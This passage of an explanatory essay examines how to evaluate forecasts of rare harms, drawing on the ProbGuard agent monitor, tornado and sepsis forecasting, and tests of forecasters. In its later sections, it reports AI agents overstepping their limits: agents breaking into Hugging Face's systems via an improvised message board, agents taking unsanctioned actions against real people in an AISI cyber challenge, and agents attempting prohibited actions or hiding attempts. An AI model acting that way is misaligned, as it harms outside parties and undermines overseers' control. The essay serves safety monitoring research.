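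ProbGuard treats two situations as the same state if they have the same answers to every question the expert chose, so it always gives them the same estimate. Suppose that in the running example, the expert's only question is whether a run has the flag. The learned harm rates for the two answers are then 5% and 1%. These are the coarse forecaster's estimates, and they pass the check for the reason given earlier for smaller information sets. If ProbGuard intervenes when the estimated chance of staying safe falls below 90%, it never intervenes in these runs. More data would not change that, but adding a question about the sign would let it stop the 500 runs with a 21% risk.

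The guarantee covers sampling error. With enough runs, the estimate is within ε of the true probability, with probability at least 1 − δ. The true probability here is that of a Markov chain over the same simplified states, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover errors caused by an inadequate simplification. For an error of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, they calculate that ProbGuard would need between 185 and 1,016 runs in driving, and between 530 and about 100,000 for a stronger guarantee in household tasks. They used 30 runs per scenario, to test whether the monitor was useful with a realistic amount of data. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would be too loose for a rare harm, because the true risk could be 11.5% when the estimate is 2%.

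In the household tests, GPT-4o-mini controlled a simulated robot. When the estimated chance of staying safe fell below a threshold, ProbGuard either stopped the run or added a warning to the model's prompt. The last column is a comparison calculated here from the results. It gives the share of tasks that would remain if a monitor stopped runs at random, before they began, until the unsafe rate was equally low:

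| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed | Completed with random stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 40.63% | 59.38% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% | 42.6% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% | 31.2% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% | 7.6% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% | 3.8% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% | not comparable |

The strictest stopping rule reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.6%, but the robot completed only about one task in ten. At every threshold, though, it completed more tasks than with random stopping, so the estimates seem to carry information about which runs will go wrong.

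Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.4% and preserved 80.4% of the completed tasks. This is a better compromise but weaker evidence about the forecasts, because a warning might make the model more careful whenever it arrives. Wang and colleagues do not report a test with warnings at random moments.

They also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator, in seven scenarios that led to a collision or a traffic violation. They measured false alarms on separate safe drives:

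| Threshold | Shortest average warning | Longest average warning | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 seconds | 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 seconds | 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 70% | 0.77 seconds | 38.66 seconds | 100% |

At the 70% threshold, ProbGuard gave its longest warnings but also raised an alarm in every safe drive, as an always-on alarm would. The 30% threshold separated dangerous drives from safe ones, but in one scenario the average warning was 0.01 seconds, too short to be useful.

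Wang and colleagues describe the estimates as well calibrated. In a difficult left turn, for example, the estimated risk of a collision rises from 47.15% to 56.78% when another vehicle has priority. A rise is plausible, but Wang and colleagues do not compare these figures with how often the car crashed.

### Where would a missing warning sign be noticed?

The three designs differ most when the data contain the sign but the forecast ignores it:

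| Design | What the guarantee takes for granted | Sign in the data, ignored by the forecast | Sign absent from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious bound | The true theory is a candidate | Outcomes favour a theory that uses the sign, if there is one | Not noticed |
| Scientist AI predictor | The prior and the dataset | The training loss stays above zero | Not noticed |
| ProbGuard | The expert's questions | Noticed only by someone who returns to the raw records | Not noticed |

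In principle, the Scientist AI predictor has the best protection against ignoring a recorded sign, because no person has to think of the sign in advance. ProbGuard depends entirely on the expert's foresight, but its omissions are easier to find, because anyone can read the list of questions and see that the sign is missing. An evaluator can't read a neural network's weights this way and would need another method, such as planting warning signs and checking whether the estimates change.

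When the sign is absent from the data, comparing the forecasts with outcomes won't reveal it either, because 5% of the flagged runs end in harm, as predicted. Someone would have to investigate the 125 harmful runs in that group and discover that 105 of them shared something the system never recorded.

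## How many outcomes does it take to expose an uninformative forecast of a rare harm?

An investigation like that needs harmful runs to study, and there are few when the harm is rare. Because so many runs are safe, a forecaster who knows nothing can get a very good score.

### A good score compared with what?

The constant forecaster's Brier score of 0.0196 is much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, but only because the harm is rare. If 0.1% of runs ended in harm, a forecaster who stated the base rate would score about 0.001 without knowing anything more about the runs.

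A skill score corrects for this by comparing a forecaster with a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / reference score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 100%, one who does no better than the reference has 0%, and one who does worse has a negative skill. With the base rate as the reference, the Brier scores at stage 1 give:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0196 | 0% |
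| Coarse | 0.0193 | 1.5% |
| Informed | 0.0177 | 9.7% |
| Slow | 0.018175 | 7.3% |
| Coin-flip | 0.0197 | −0.5% |
| Bold | 0.0392 | −100% |

A calibrated forecaster's skill is the share of the uncertainty it resolves. The slow forecaster also resolves 9.7%, but miscalibration lowers its skill by 2.4 points.

Measuring skill against a forecaster who always says 50% almost eliminates the difference between the constant forecaster, whose skill is 92.2%, and the informed forecaster, whose skill is 92.9%.

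### Finley's tornado forecasts

Meteorologists learned this lesson in 1884, when John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, tells the story. From March to May, Finley stated twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts were favourable for tornadoes. To check his work, he treated "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavourable" as a forecast of none:

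| Forecast | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

John Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published his results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a person who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time, without studying the weather.

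Gilbert proposed subtracting the successes that chance would produce. A forecaster who issued 100 warnings at random would have caught 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 tornadoes on average, which leaves Finley with 26.2. There were 123 occasions with a warning, a tornado or both, and the same subtraction reduces them to 121.2. Finley's score is therefore 26.2/121.2 = 0.216.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster made some of the forecasts and a random one made the rest. The infallible forecaster's share is the proportion of tornadoes with a warning minus the proportion of tornado-free occasions with one, or 54.9% − 2.6% = 52.3%.

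M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, developed a measure equal to Peirce's difference multiplied by a second difference, the tornado rate after a warning minus the rate after no warning. The second difference is 28.0% − 0.9% = 27.1%, and the product is 0.142. Murphy notes that Doolittle's measure is the square of the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. For a forecast with only two values, the measure also equals the forecast's resolution divided by the uncertainty term.

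| Measure | Finley | Never forecasting a tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Gilbert | 0.216 | 0 |
| Peirce | 0.523 | 0 |
| Doolittle | 0.142 | undefined |

Finley's warnings therefore resolved 14.2% of the uncertainty, more than the informed forecaster does in the running example. He had good information but stated it badly. If we treat his warnings as probabilities of 100% and his other forecasts as 0%, the full set has a Brier score of 0.034 and a skill of −90%. If we change those probabilities to 28% and 0.9%, the skill rises to +14%.

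The share of correct forecasts doesn't show this because it corresponds to a decision threshold of 50%, and even when Finley issued a warning, the chance of a tornado was only 28%. That chance may still be worth acting on. Nichols, another participant in the debate, wrote in 1890 that a probability too low for an ordinary forecast might justify a tornado warning.

Fifty-one tornadoes were enough to show that Finley's warnings were better than random ones. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) reports that the odds of Finley having issued a warning were about 45 times as high when a tornado occurred as when none did. The logarithm of this ratio is 3.81, with a standard error of 0.31, so it is about twelve standard errors from the zero that random warnings would give on average.

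### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

Hospitals have had a similar experience with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, supplied the model to hundreds of US hospitals. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and a high score triggers an alert.

Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospitals in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They used records of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 50%. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709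 sepsis cases (67%).

By these counts, sepsis occurred in 12.1% of the stays with an alert and 5.4% of those without one. Treated as a two-value forecast, the alerts resolved about 1.1% of the uncertainty, slightly less than the coarse forecaster does, though the full range of scores may have carried more information. As with Finley, never raising an alert would have been right more often, in 93% of stays compared with 80% for the actual alerts.

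The AUC was much lower than Epic had reported. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

Doctors often suspect sepsis before a patient meets the formal criteria, and an alert that arrives after they have begun to act tells them little. In the 2021 data, only 183 of the 843 sepsis cases that the model caught were ones where the patient had not received antibiotics in time. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the timing directly. They took 77,582 stays at the same medical centre, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and discarded the model's later predictions in two steps:

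| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as a sign of treatment. In the last row, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient, so the alert was as uninformative as the coin-flip forecaster's 3%.

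The Epic model's inputs included antibiotics, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already prescribed them. Less data early in a stay also explains part of the decline. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, though by less than the Epic model's.

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence that the model helped patients. An alert might help by prompting staff to act sooner on what they already suspect. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used the model.

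None of these researchers ran a consistency check on the model, and anyone who wanted to would first have to convert its scores to probabilities. The case is evidence of low resolution and late information. A forecaster that learns from doctors' orders could still pass the check if it cannot predict those orders from what it already knows.

Epic released a second version in 2022, and it has performed better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Using only predictions made before the doctors' first relevant order lowered that range slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so the new version seems much less dependent on the doctors' suspicions. But at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients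 had sepsis.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version on 198,494 visits without showing clinicians the scores (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Under three standard definitions, sepsis occurred in 1.2% to 2.9% of visits, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. For the definition they had trained the model on, the AUC was 0.89 overall. It did not fall when they kept only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only those made before the first lactate order.

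Results also depend on what counts as one forecast. Most studies use each patient's highest score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did this for 31,951 hospital stays and got an AUC of 0.86. They then tested, for each hour of each stay, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. They argue that the usual method favours the model because the scores to count are selected by working back from the known time of sepsis.

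A warning that comes before the patient meets the formal criteria may still come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met a widely used definition of sepsis. At two of the four health systems in the 2026 validation, the second version's median warning came only 1.9 and 4.2 hours before patients met that definition.

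A forecast can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms, because AUC does not depend on how common the harm is. In the running example, the informed forecaster's AUC is 0.74 and the coarse forecaster's is 0.69. They look almost equally good by this measure, although the informed forecaster has more than six times the skill.

### Twenty runs without a harm

The sepsis researchers had thousands of cases, but an evaluator of an AI agent may have only a few dozen runs. In 20 runs from the running example, the chance of seeing no harm is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. It takes about 150 runs to bring that chance down to 5%.

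In a sample with no harm, the forecaster with the lowest estimates gets the best score. The warning sign appears in many of these samples, and each time the informed forecaster gives an estimate of 21% and is penalized because no harm follows. The chance that a run has neither the sign nor a harm is 94.05%, so the chance that all 20 runs in a sample have neither is 0.9405²⁰, or 29%. No harm occurs in 67% of samples, so the sign appears without a harm in about 37% of them (67% − 29%, subtracted before rounding). The informed forecaster scores worse than the constant forecaster in all of that 37%.

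The next table shows why the Brier score is so unreliable here. The last column is the constant forecaster's penalty minus the informed forecaster's, so a positive number favours the informed forecaster:

| Type of run | Share of runs | Advantage of the informed forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, harm | 1.05% | +0.3363 |
| Sign, no harm | 3.95% | −0.0437 |
| No sign, harm | 0.95% | −0.0197 |
| No sign, no harm | 94.05% | +0.0003 |

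Nearly all of the informed forecaster's advantage comes from about one run in a hundred. A sample of 20 runs usually contains no such run, and then a single run of either middle type puts the informed forecaster behind. The constant forecaster has the better score in about 52% of all samples of 20 runs, so an evaluator who chose the forecaster with the better score would do slightly worse than by tossing a coin.

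A skill score does not help with such a small sample. In 20 runs without a harm, the observed base rate is zero, so the reference score is also zero and the skill is undefined. Clayton, who joined the debate over Finley's forecasts in 1889, objected to Gilbert's measure because it took the frequency of tornadoes from the period being scored instead of from earlier records. Using earlier records can avoid the undefined score here, but the informed forecaster would still have negative skill whenever the sign had appeared.

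### How many harms are enough?

Averaged over all runs, the informed forecaster's advantage in the last column is 0.0019, and its standard deviation is about 0.0355. A standard formula gives the number of independent runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of this size at the usual 5% significance level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0355 / 0.0019)² ≈ 2,750

About 55 of those runs would end in harm. With the logarithmic score, the same calculation gives about 1,375 runs and 28 harms, because this score gives relatively less weight to the rare runs that dominate the Brier score.

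An evaluator who only wants to know whether the forecasts are related to the harm needs far fewer outcomes. She can wait for five harms, which takes about 250 runs on average, and count how many occurred in runs that the forecaster had put at 21%. Such runs are 5% of the total, so if the forecasts were unrelated to the harm, there would be a 2.3% chance that two or more of the five harms occurred in them. For the informed forecaster, the chance is 84%, because just over half of all harms occur in runs with the sign.

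These are the numbers of harms needed to tell each forecaster from the constant one:

| Test | Informed | Coarse |
|---|---|---|
| Better Brier score | 55 | 80 |
| Better logarithmic score | 28 | 55 |
| Harms concentrated in the runs with the higher forecast | 5 | 13 |

Five harms would usually also expose the forecaster that picks its 500 high-risk runs at random. If its forecasts were right, the chance that none of the five harms fell among the runs it gave a 21% risk would be 2.4%. Because it picks those runs at random, the chance is actually 77%.

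It takes even fewer outcomes to discredit a constant forecast that is far too low. If a forecaster always says 0.001%, that implies about a 0.1% chance of any harm in the first 100 runs, so a single harm in those runs is strong evidence against the forecast. Counting harms won't discredit the constant 2% forecaster in the same way, because its forecast of the total is correct.

Counting harms by group shows that a forecaster can tell riskier runs from safer ones, but not that its probabilities are accurate. After 250 runs, only about 12 have had the warning sign, far too few to distinguish a 21% risk from a 40% one. Even 100 runs with the sign, which would take about 2,000 runs in all, would leave a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

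The number of harms matters more than the number of runs. If all the harm rates in the example were a tenth as high, the comparison of Brier scores would need about 65 harms instead of 55, but collecting them would take 32,500 runs. The count by group would still need five harms, which would take about 2,500 runs.

All these figures assume that the runs are independent. Five harms caused by one software fault are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. The evaluator must also decide which forecasts count as high before looking at the outcomes, or she may choose a cutoff that fits the harms she has seen.

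### When prevention hides the outcome

So far every run has continued to its end. But if people intervene because of a forecast, they may never find out whether it was right.

Suppose the operator relies on the informed forecaster and keeps her 10% threshold. She halts all 500 runs with the sign, and none of them ends in harm. An evaluator who sees only the forecasts and outcomes finds 500 forecasts of 21% followed by no harm, which looks like a serial false alarm. The other 9,500 runs still produce 95 harms. The scores then depend on how the evaluator treats the halted runs:

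| Treatment of the halted runs | Informed | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| What the scores would be if nobody had intervened | 0.0177 | 0.0196 |
| Counted as safe | 0.0116 | 0.0095 |
| Left out | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |

Counting the halted runs as safe reverses the ranking, and the informed forecaster scores worse because the operator acted on its warnings. Leaving them out is fairer, but the informed forecaster then forecasts 1% in every remaining run, so it has no resolution. Its tiny lead comes only from the lower base rate among those runs. Collecting more runs would not fix either problem, because the operator would halt the informative ones too.

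The operator could let a random tenth of the flagged runs continue. About 10 or 11 of those 50 runs would end in harm, which would be ample evidence that the warnings are informative. But she would have to accept those harms to get that evidence, and no one should do so when the harm is catastrophic.

Hospitals can sometimes avoid this dilemma by hiding the scores from staff, as Dutta and colleagues did, because doctors then treat patients as usual. Even so, that treatment may prevent some of the cases the model predicted.

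Intervention can also make a forecaster look better than it is. In the 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders and so help the patient meet the definition. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but they consider a large effect unlikely because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version was introduced and staff had already been receiving alerts from the old one. The count also left out patients who had sepsis but were not treated for it.

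Finley's record of outcomes was also incomplete. He had reports from more than 800 stations but considered that too few stations to cover the territory, so some of his 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

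## What evidence can be gathered before the harm occurs?

An evaluator may be unable to wait for harmful runs, or unwilling to let any happen, but no statistic calculated from the forecasts alone can show whether the forecaster is informative.

### Two worlds with the same forecasts

Suppose there are two worlds that look the same until the outcomes arrive. In one, the warning sign matters, as it has so far in the running example. In the other, it means nothing once the flag is known:

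| Runs | Number | Harmful if the sign matters | Harmful if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign and flag | 500 | 105 | 25 |
| Flag only | 2,000 | 20 | 100 |
| Neither | 7,500 | 75 | 75 |

In both worlds, the coarse forecaster assigns a 5% risk to the flagged runs and 1% to the rest, and both figures are calibrated. If the sign does not matter, the forecaster already uses all the useful information. If the sign does matter, it fails to identify 500 runs with a 21% risk.

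A test that uses only the estimates has the same input in both worlds, so it must reject the coarse forecaster equally often in both. If it rejected the forecaster 90% of the time in the world where the sign matters, it would also do so 90% of the time in the other world, where the forecaster has done nothing wrong. Adding a record of the sign to the test would not help, because the sign appears in the same 500 runs in both worlds.

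The informed forecaster also passes the consistency check in both worlds. But in the world where the sign doesn't predict harm, its 21% forecast is about four times too high, and its Brier score is 0.0209, worse than the constant forecaster's 0.0196.

The evaluator therefore has to find out two things: whether the sign matters and whether the forecaster uses it.

### Planted warning signs

A tester can check whether a forecaster uses a sign by adding the sign to the record of an ordinary run and asking for a new estimate. In the running example, the sign never appears without the flag, so adding it to an unflagged run also sets the flag. The coarse forecaster then raises its estimate from 1% to 5%, and the tester may wrongly conclude that it uses the sign.

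The tester can avoid this mistake with harmless look-alikes, which here are runs with the flag but not the sign:

| Forecaster | Ordinary run | Sign planted | Look-alike | Planted minus look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Coarse | 1% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Informed | 1% | 21% | 1% | 20 points |
| Slow | 1.5% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 10 points |
| Coin-flip | 1% or 3% | 1% or 3% | 1% or 3% | 0 on average |

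The coin-flip forecaster flips its coin again for each record, so it gives the planted version the higher estimate in a quarter of pairs. The chance that it does so in all of ten pairs is about one in a million.

The sign occurs naturally in one run out of twenty, but this test is quick because a tester can add the sign to as many records as she likes and no run has to end in harm.

The result is evidence about the forecaster rather than the danger, though, because the informed forecaster responds to the planted sign in both worlds, including the one where it shouldn't. The test also checks the direction of the response better than its size, since a forecaster that jumped from 1% to 60% would pass too.

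Averages can hide the effect of a sign that matters only in combination with something else. In the earlier machine example, harm occurs only when the spare part does not match the setting. Swapping the part therefore raises a well-informed estimate from 0% to 4% in half of the runs and lowers it from 4% to 0% in the other half. The average change is zero, so the tester has to look at individual cases.

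Editing can also leave traces, such as a timestamp out of order. If these traces appear only in the planted versions, a forecaster may respond to them rather than to the sign, so the tester should produce the look-alikes with the same editing process.

Incident records can suggest which signs to plant. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, reviewed 22 incidents in which AI agents acted beyond their approved limits or tried to. In the largest, OpenAI's agents set up an improvised message board during an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, yet 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Bouke calculates

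(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

so a task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had. An impossible task may therefore be a warning sign for this kind of behaviour. A tester could plant one and see whether a monitor's estimate rises. A suitable look-alike would be a task that is just as hard but has a solution, because the ratio does not show whether impossibility or mere difficulty was responsible.

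A tester can plant only the signs she knows about. If she has never noticed the warning sign, the coarse forecaster will pass every test she thinks of.

### Near misses and first steps towards harm

Serious harms are rare, but milder or earlier events are often common enough to score forecasts against. An evaluator can ask for forecasts of those events, wait to see which ones happen, and calculate a skill score as in the previous section.

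Suppose the harm in the running example is a forbidden payment. The agent has to attempt the payment, and the bank's filter has to let it through. Here are two ways to arrive at the same risks of 21% and 1%:

| | Attempts with the sign | Attempts without it | Share let through with the sign | Share let through without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sign predicts attempts | 84% | 4% | 25% | 25% |
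| The sign predicts filter failures | 25% | 25% | 84% | 4% |

In the first row, 8% of runs contain an attempt, so attempts are four times as common as harms. Collecting five attempts, enough to show that the forecasts are related to the event, takes about 60 runs, compared with 250 for five harms. Showing that the informed forecaster has a better Brier score than the base rate would take about 270 runs instead of 2,750.

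The evaluator needs a separate forecast of the attempt. The informed forecaster's 21% is the correct probability of harm, but it would look far too low if the evaluator scored it against attempts.

In the second row, the agent makes an attempt in a quarter of all runs, with or without the sign, so the best forecast of an attempt is 25% in every run. The informed forecaster therefore has no advantage over a constant one on attempts, although it is much better at predicting harm. Conversely, a forecaster might predict attempts well by recognising clumsy ones that the filter always blocks, without knowing which runs will end in harm.

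Scoring a forecaster on milder events therefore relies on an assumption, which is that skill at predicting them carries over to the harm.

In Bouke's account of loss of control, the chance that an agent exceeds its limits at each step is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that its surroundings let it succeed. He warns that these two factors don't neatly separate the agent from its environment, since what an agent tries depends on what seems possible. The share of attempts that succeed also varies a lot, so an evaluator can't convert attempts into harms at a fixed rate. In one study he cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. In another, a model attempted them in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three.

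The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the capabilities of leading AI models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by agents based on seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

These counts would be enough to score forecasts of unsanctioned action. One model took part in 43 of the 122 runs and accounted for nine of the 10 that had unsanctioned action. Another took part in 35 and accounted for the tenth. The remaining 44 runs had none. A forecaster who knew these three rates in advance would have resolved about 12% of the uncertainty.

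But the 10 runs provide less evidence than 10 independent runs would. AISI reports that the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours, mostly from one sustained line of activity, and that some agents reused accounts an earlier agent had left behind. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. A forecaster that did well on these runs might have learned to recognise the faulty prompt.

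Few evaluations record what an evaluator needs to use attempts this way. Bouke examined 102 published evaluations of agent safety and found that only 11 fully separated blocked attempts from successful ones, and another 12 did so partly. Incident reports are no substitute, because people usually write them after an attempt succeeds and leave out how many failed before it. The counts will also be too low if an agent hides its attempts.

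The chance of harm also depends on how many attempts the agent is allowed. Suppose that at each attempt an agent has a 1% chance of exceeding its limits and a 1% chance of finishing its task properly. Bouke's formula gives about a 9% chance that it exceeds its limits if the evaluation stops it after 10 attempts, and about a 43% chance if it is stopped after 100. A forecaster scored on short evaluations could therefore be badly wrong about long deployments.

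Researchers who work with human experts face a similar problem when the quantity of interest will stay unknown for years. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes a method that gives experts more weight if they do well on seed variables, which are quantities from their own field that the analyst can check. Other researchers have tested the method by calculating the weights from some of the seed variables and testing them on the rest.

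An evaluator of harm forecasts could check whether the forecasters who best predict blocked attempts also best predict small losses. If they do, it becomes more plausible that they would also best predict large losses, but only large losses could confirm this.

### A forecaster that knows more

A better-informed forecaster can reveal signs that the tester has not thought of. Suppose the coarse forecaster is a cheap automatic monitor, and the operator pays investigators to read the full logs of 200 runs chosen at random. About ten of those runs have the warning sign. If the investigators recognise it, they give these runs a 21% chance of harm, compared with the monitor's 5%, and the operator can ask them what they saw.

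She can also compare the two sets of estimates before any outcome is known. If both sets are calibrated and the investigators have all the monitor's information, the investigators' estimates must average 5% over the flagged runs, as the informed forecaster's do. The forecaster that picks 500 runs at random and puts them at 21% averages only 2% over the flagged runs, so it can't be a better-informed version of the coarse forecaster.

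But the informed forecaster would pass this comparison in both worlds, even though its extra information is useless in one of them. The operator can use disagreements between forecasters to choose which runs to investigate, but she needs outcomes to find out which forecaster is right.

Even when outcomes are known, a test of a single forecaster can be weak. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) reviews the reasons. In 1998, Foster and Vohra constructed a method of randomising forecasts that lets a forecaster with no knowledge pass the calibration test however the data turn out. Sandroni's 2003 result extended this to a much wider range of tests. The weakness comes from the reasonable-looking requirement that anyone who states the true probabilities should pass, whatever those probabilities are.

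Pomatto gives an example of how a forecaster can pass a test without knowing anything about the coin it is forecasting. The forecaster must assign a probability to every possible sequence of ten tosses, and it passes if it gave the sequence that occurs a higher probability than a benchmark did. The benchmark assumes a fair coin, so it gives each of the 1,024 sequences a probability of 1/1,024. The forecaster can pick one sequence at random, give it a probability of zero, and give each of the others 1/1,023. It then has about a 99.9% chance of passing, whether or not the coin is fair, because it fails only if the sequence it picked occurs.

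Pomatto's remedy is to restrict the theories a forecaster may submit. He proves that a test can separate informed from uninformed forecasters exactly when some prior over the permitted theories gives a Bayesian observer forecasts that are far enough from those of every permitted theory. The best test compares the forecaster with such an observer.

Suppose the only permitted theories are that a coin has some fixed bias, and the forecaster has to name the bias before 1,000 tosses. The Bayesian observer starts by treating every bias as equally plausible and updates after each toss. If 300 tosses land heads, a forecaster who named 30% gave the sequence about 28 times the probability that the observer did, and passes. To pass, a forecaster has to name a bias within about four percentage points of 30%, so someone who names one at random has about a 7.5% chance of passing.

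For harm forecasts, the result depends on which theories the evaluator permits. If she permits only theories in which the risk depends on the flag, the coarse forecaster can submit its theory and pass, but the informed forecaster's theory is not allowed.

Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2012), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, use a different restriction. Their forecaster must name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An expert who knows the process passes, and an uninformed forecaster cannot manipulate the test. They show that no such test is possible if all theories are allowed.

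*Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) compares the forecaster's predictions with the tester's own. The forecaster passes only if it eventually has given the observed outcomes a higher probability than the tester did, and if the sum of the squared differences between their forecasts grows without limit. Without the second condition, a forecaster could pass by differing from the tester until it was ahead by luck and then copying her forecasts forever.

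If the tester in the running example forecasts 2% for every run, the constant forecaster fails Stewart's test because its forecasts never differ from hers. The coin-flip forecaster fails because its forecasts differ from hers but are less accurate. The coarse, slow and informed forecasters pass in the long run. Unlike the consistency check, this test rejects both forecasters that have no information about individual runs and passes the slow one. It can also fail a true expert, but only if the tester quickly learns the right probabilities on her own, in which case she may not need the expert.

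The coarse forecaster passes Stewart's test because it has information the tester lacks. To expose it, she needs to compare it with a forecaster that uses the sign. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. The test multiplies the probabilities each expert gave to what happened and compares the products.

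In the running example, the logarithm of the ratio of the informed forecaster's product to the coarse forecaster's grows by an average of 0.0127 per run. A tester who starts with even odds needs a ratio of 19 to be 95% sure. Reaching that ratio takes about 230 runs on average, of which four or five would end in harm.

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, instead group the cases by what all the forecasters said and check each forecaster's calibration within every group. They call this cross-calibration. With the informed and coarse forecasters, the groups are:

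| Informed says | Coarse says | Runs | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 5% | 500 | 21% |
| 1% | 5% | 2,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 7,500 | 1% |

The coarse forecaster passes an ordinary calibration test because the first two groups together have the 5% harm rate it forecast. Under cross-calibration, it fails in both of those groups, while the informed forecaster is right in all three. If the sign did not help predict harm, the first two groups would each have a harm rate of 5%, so the coarse forecaster would pass cross-calibration and the informed one would fail.

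Feinberg and Stewart prove that a true expert passes their test whatever the other forecasters do. They also prove that a false expert tested alongside a true one fails, except when the true process belongs to a set that is small in a topological sense. Unlike Al-Najjar and Weinstein, they cannot set one time limit that works for every case.

Neither comparison helps much if the forecasters miss the same things. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test still picks a winner when neither expert is informed. A stricter version of cross-calibration usually stops two false experts from both passing, but it also fails some true experts and does not work if the false ones coordinate their random choices. Two copies of the coarse forecaster would agree on every run, so cross-calibration would be no stronger than ordinary calibration, and both copies would pass. Two monitors built on the same language model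 could have this problem without anyone intending it.

All these tests need outcomes, but an evaluator can apply them to near misses if she assumes that skill at predicting near misses carries over to predicting harm. For example, she could compare the monitor with the investigators on attempted payments before any payment has gone through.

### What the forecaster read, and what it could have read

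An operator can also record, for each estimate, what information existed at the time, what the forecaster received, and when it was received. In the running example, the record might show that the coarse forecaster received the flag but never the detailed log containing the sign.

That would be strong evidence that the forecaster cannot use the sign, and it requires no outcomes. It would also settle some questions that the estimates leave open. If the sign reached the forecaster only at stage 2, an estimate that didn't change until then was correct, and the sign was delivered late. If the sign was there at stage 1, the forecaster was slow. If no sensor recorded the sign, replacing the forecaster would not help.

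In the hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model, such a record would have shown which alerts came after doctors had already begun treatment.

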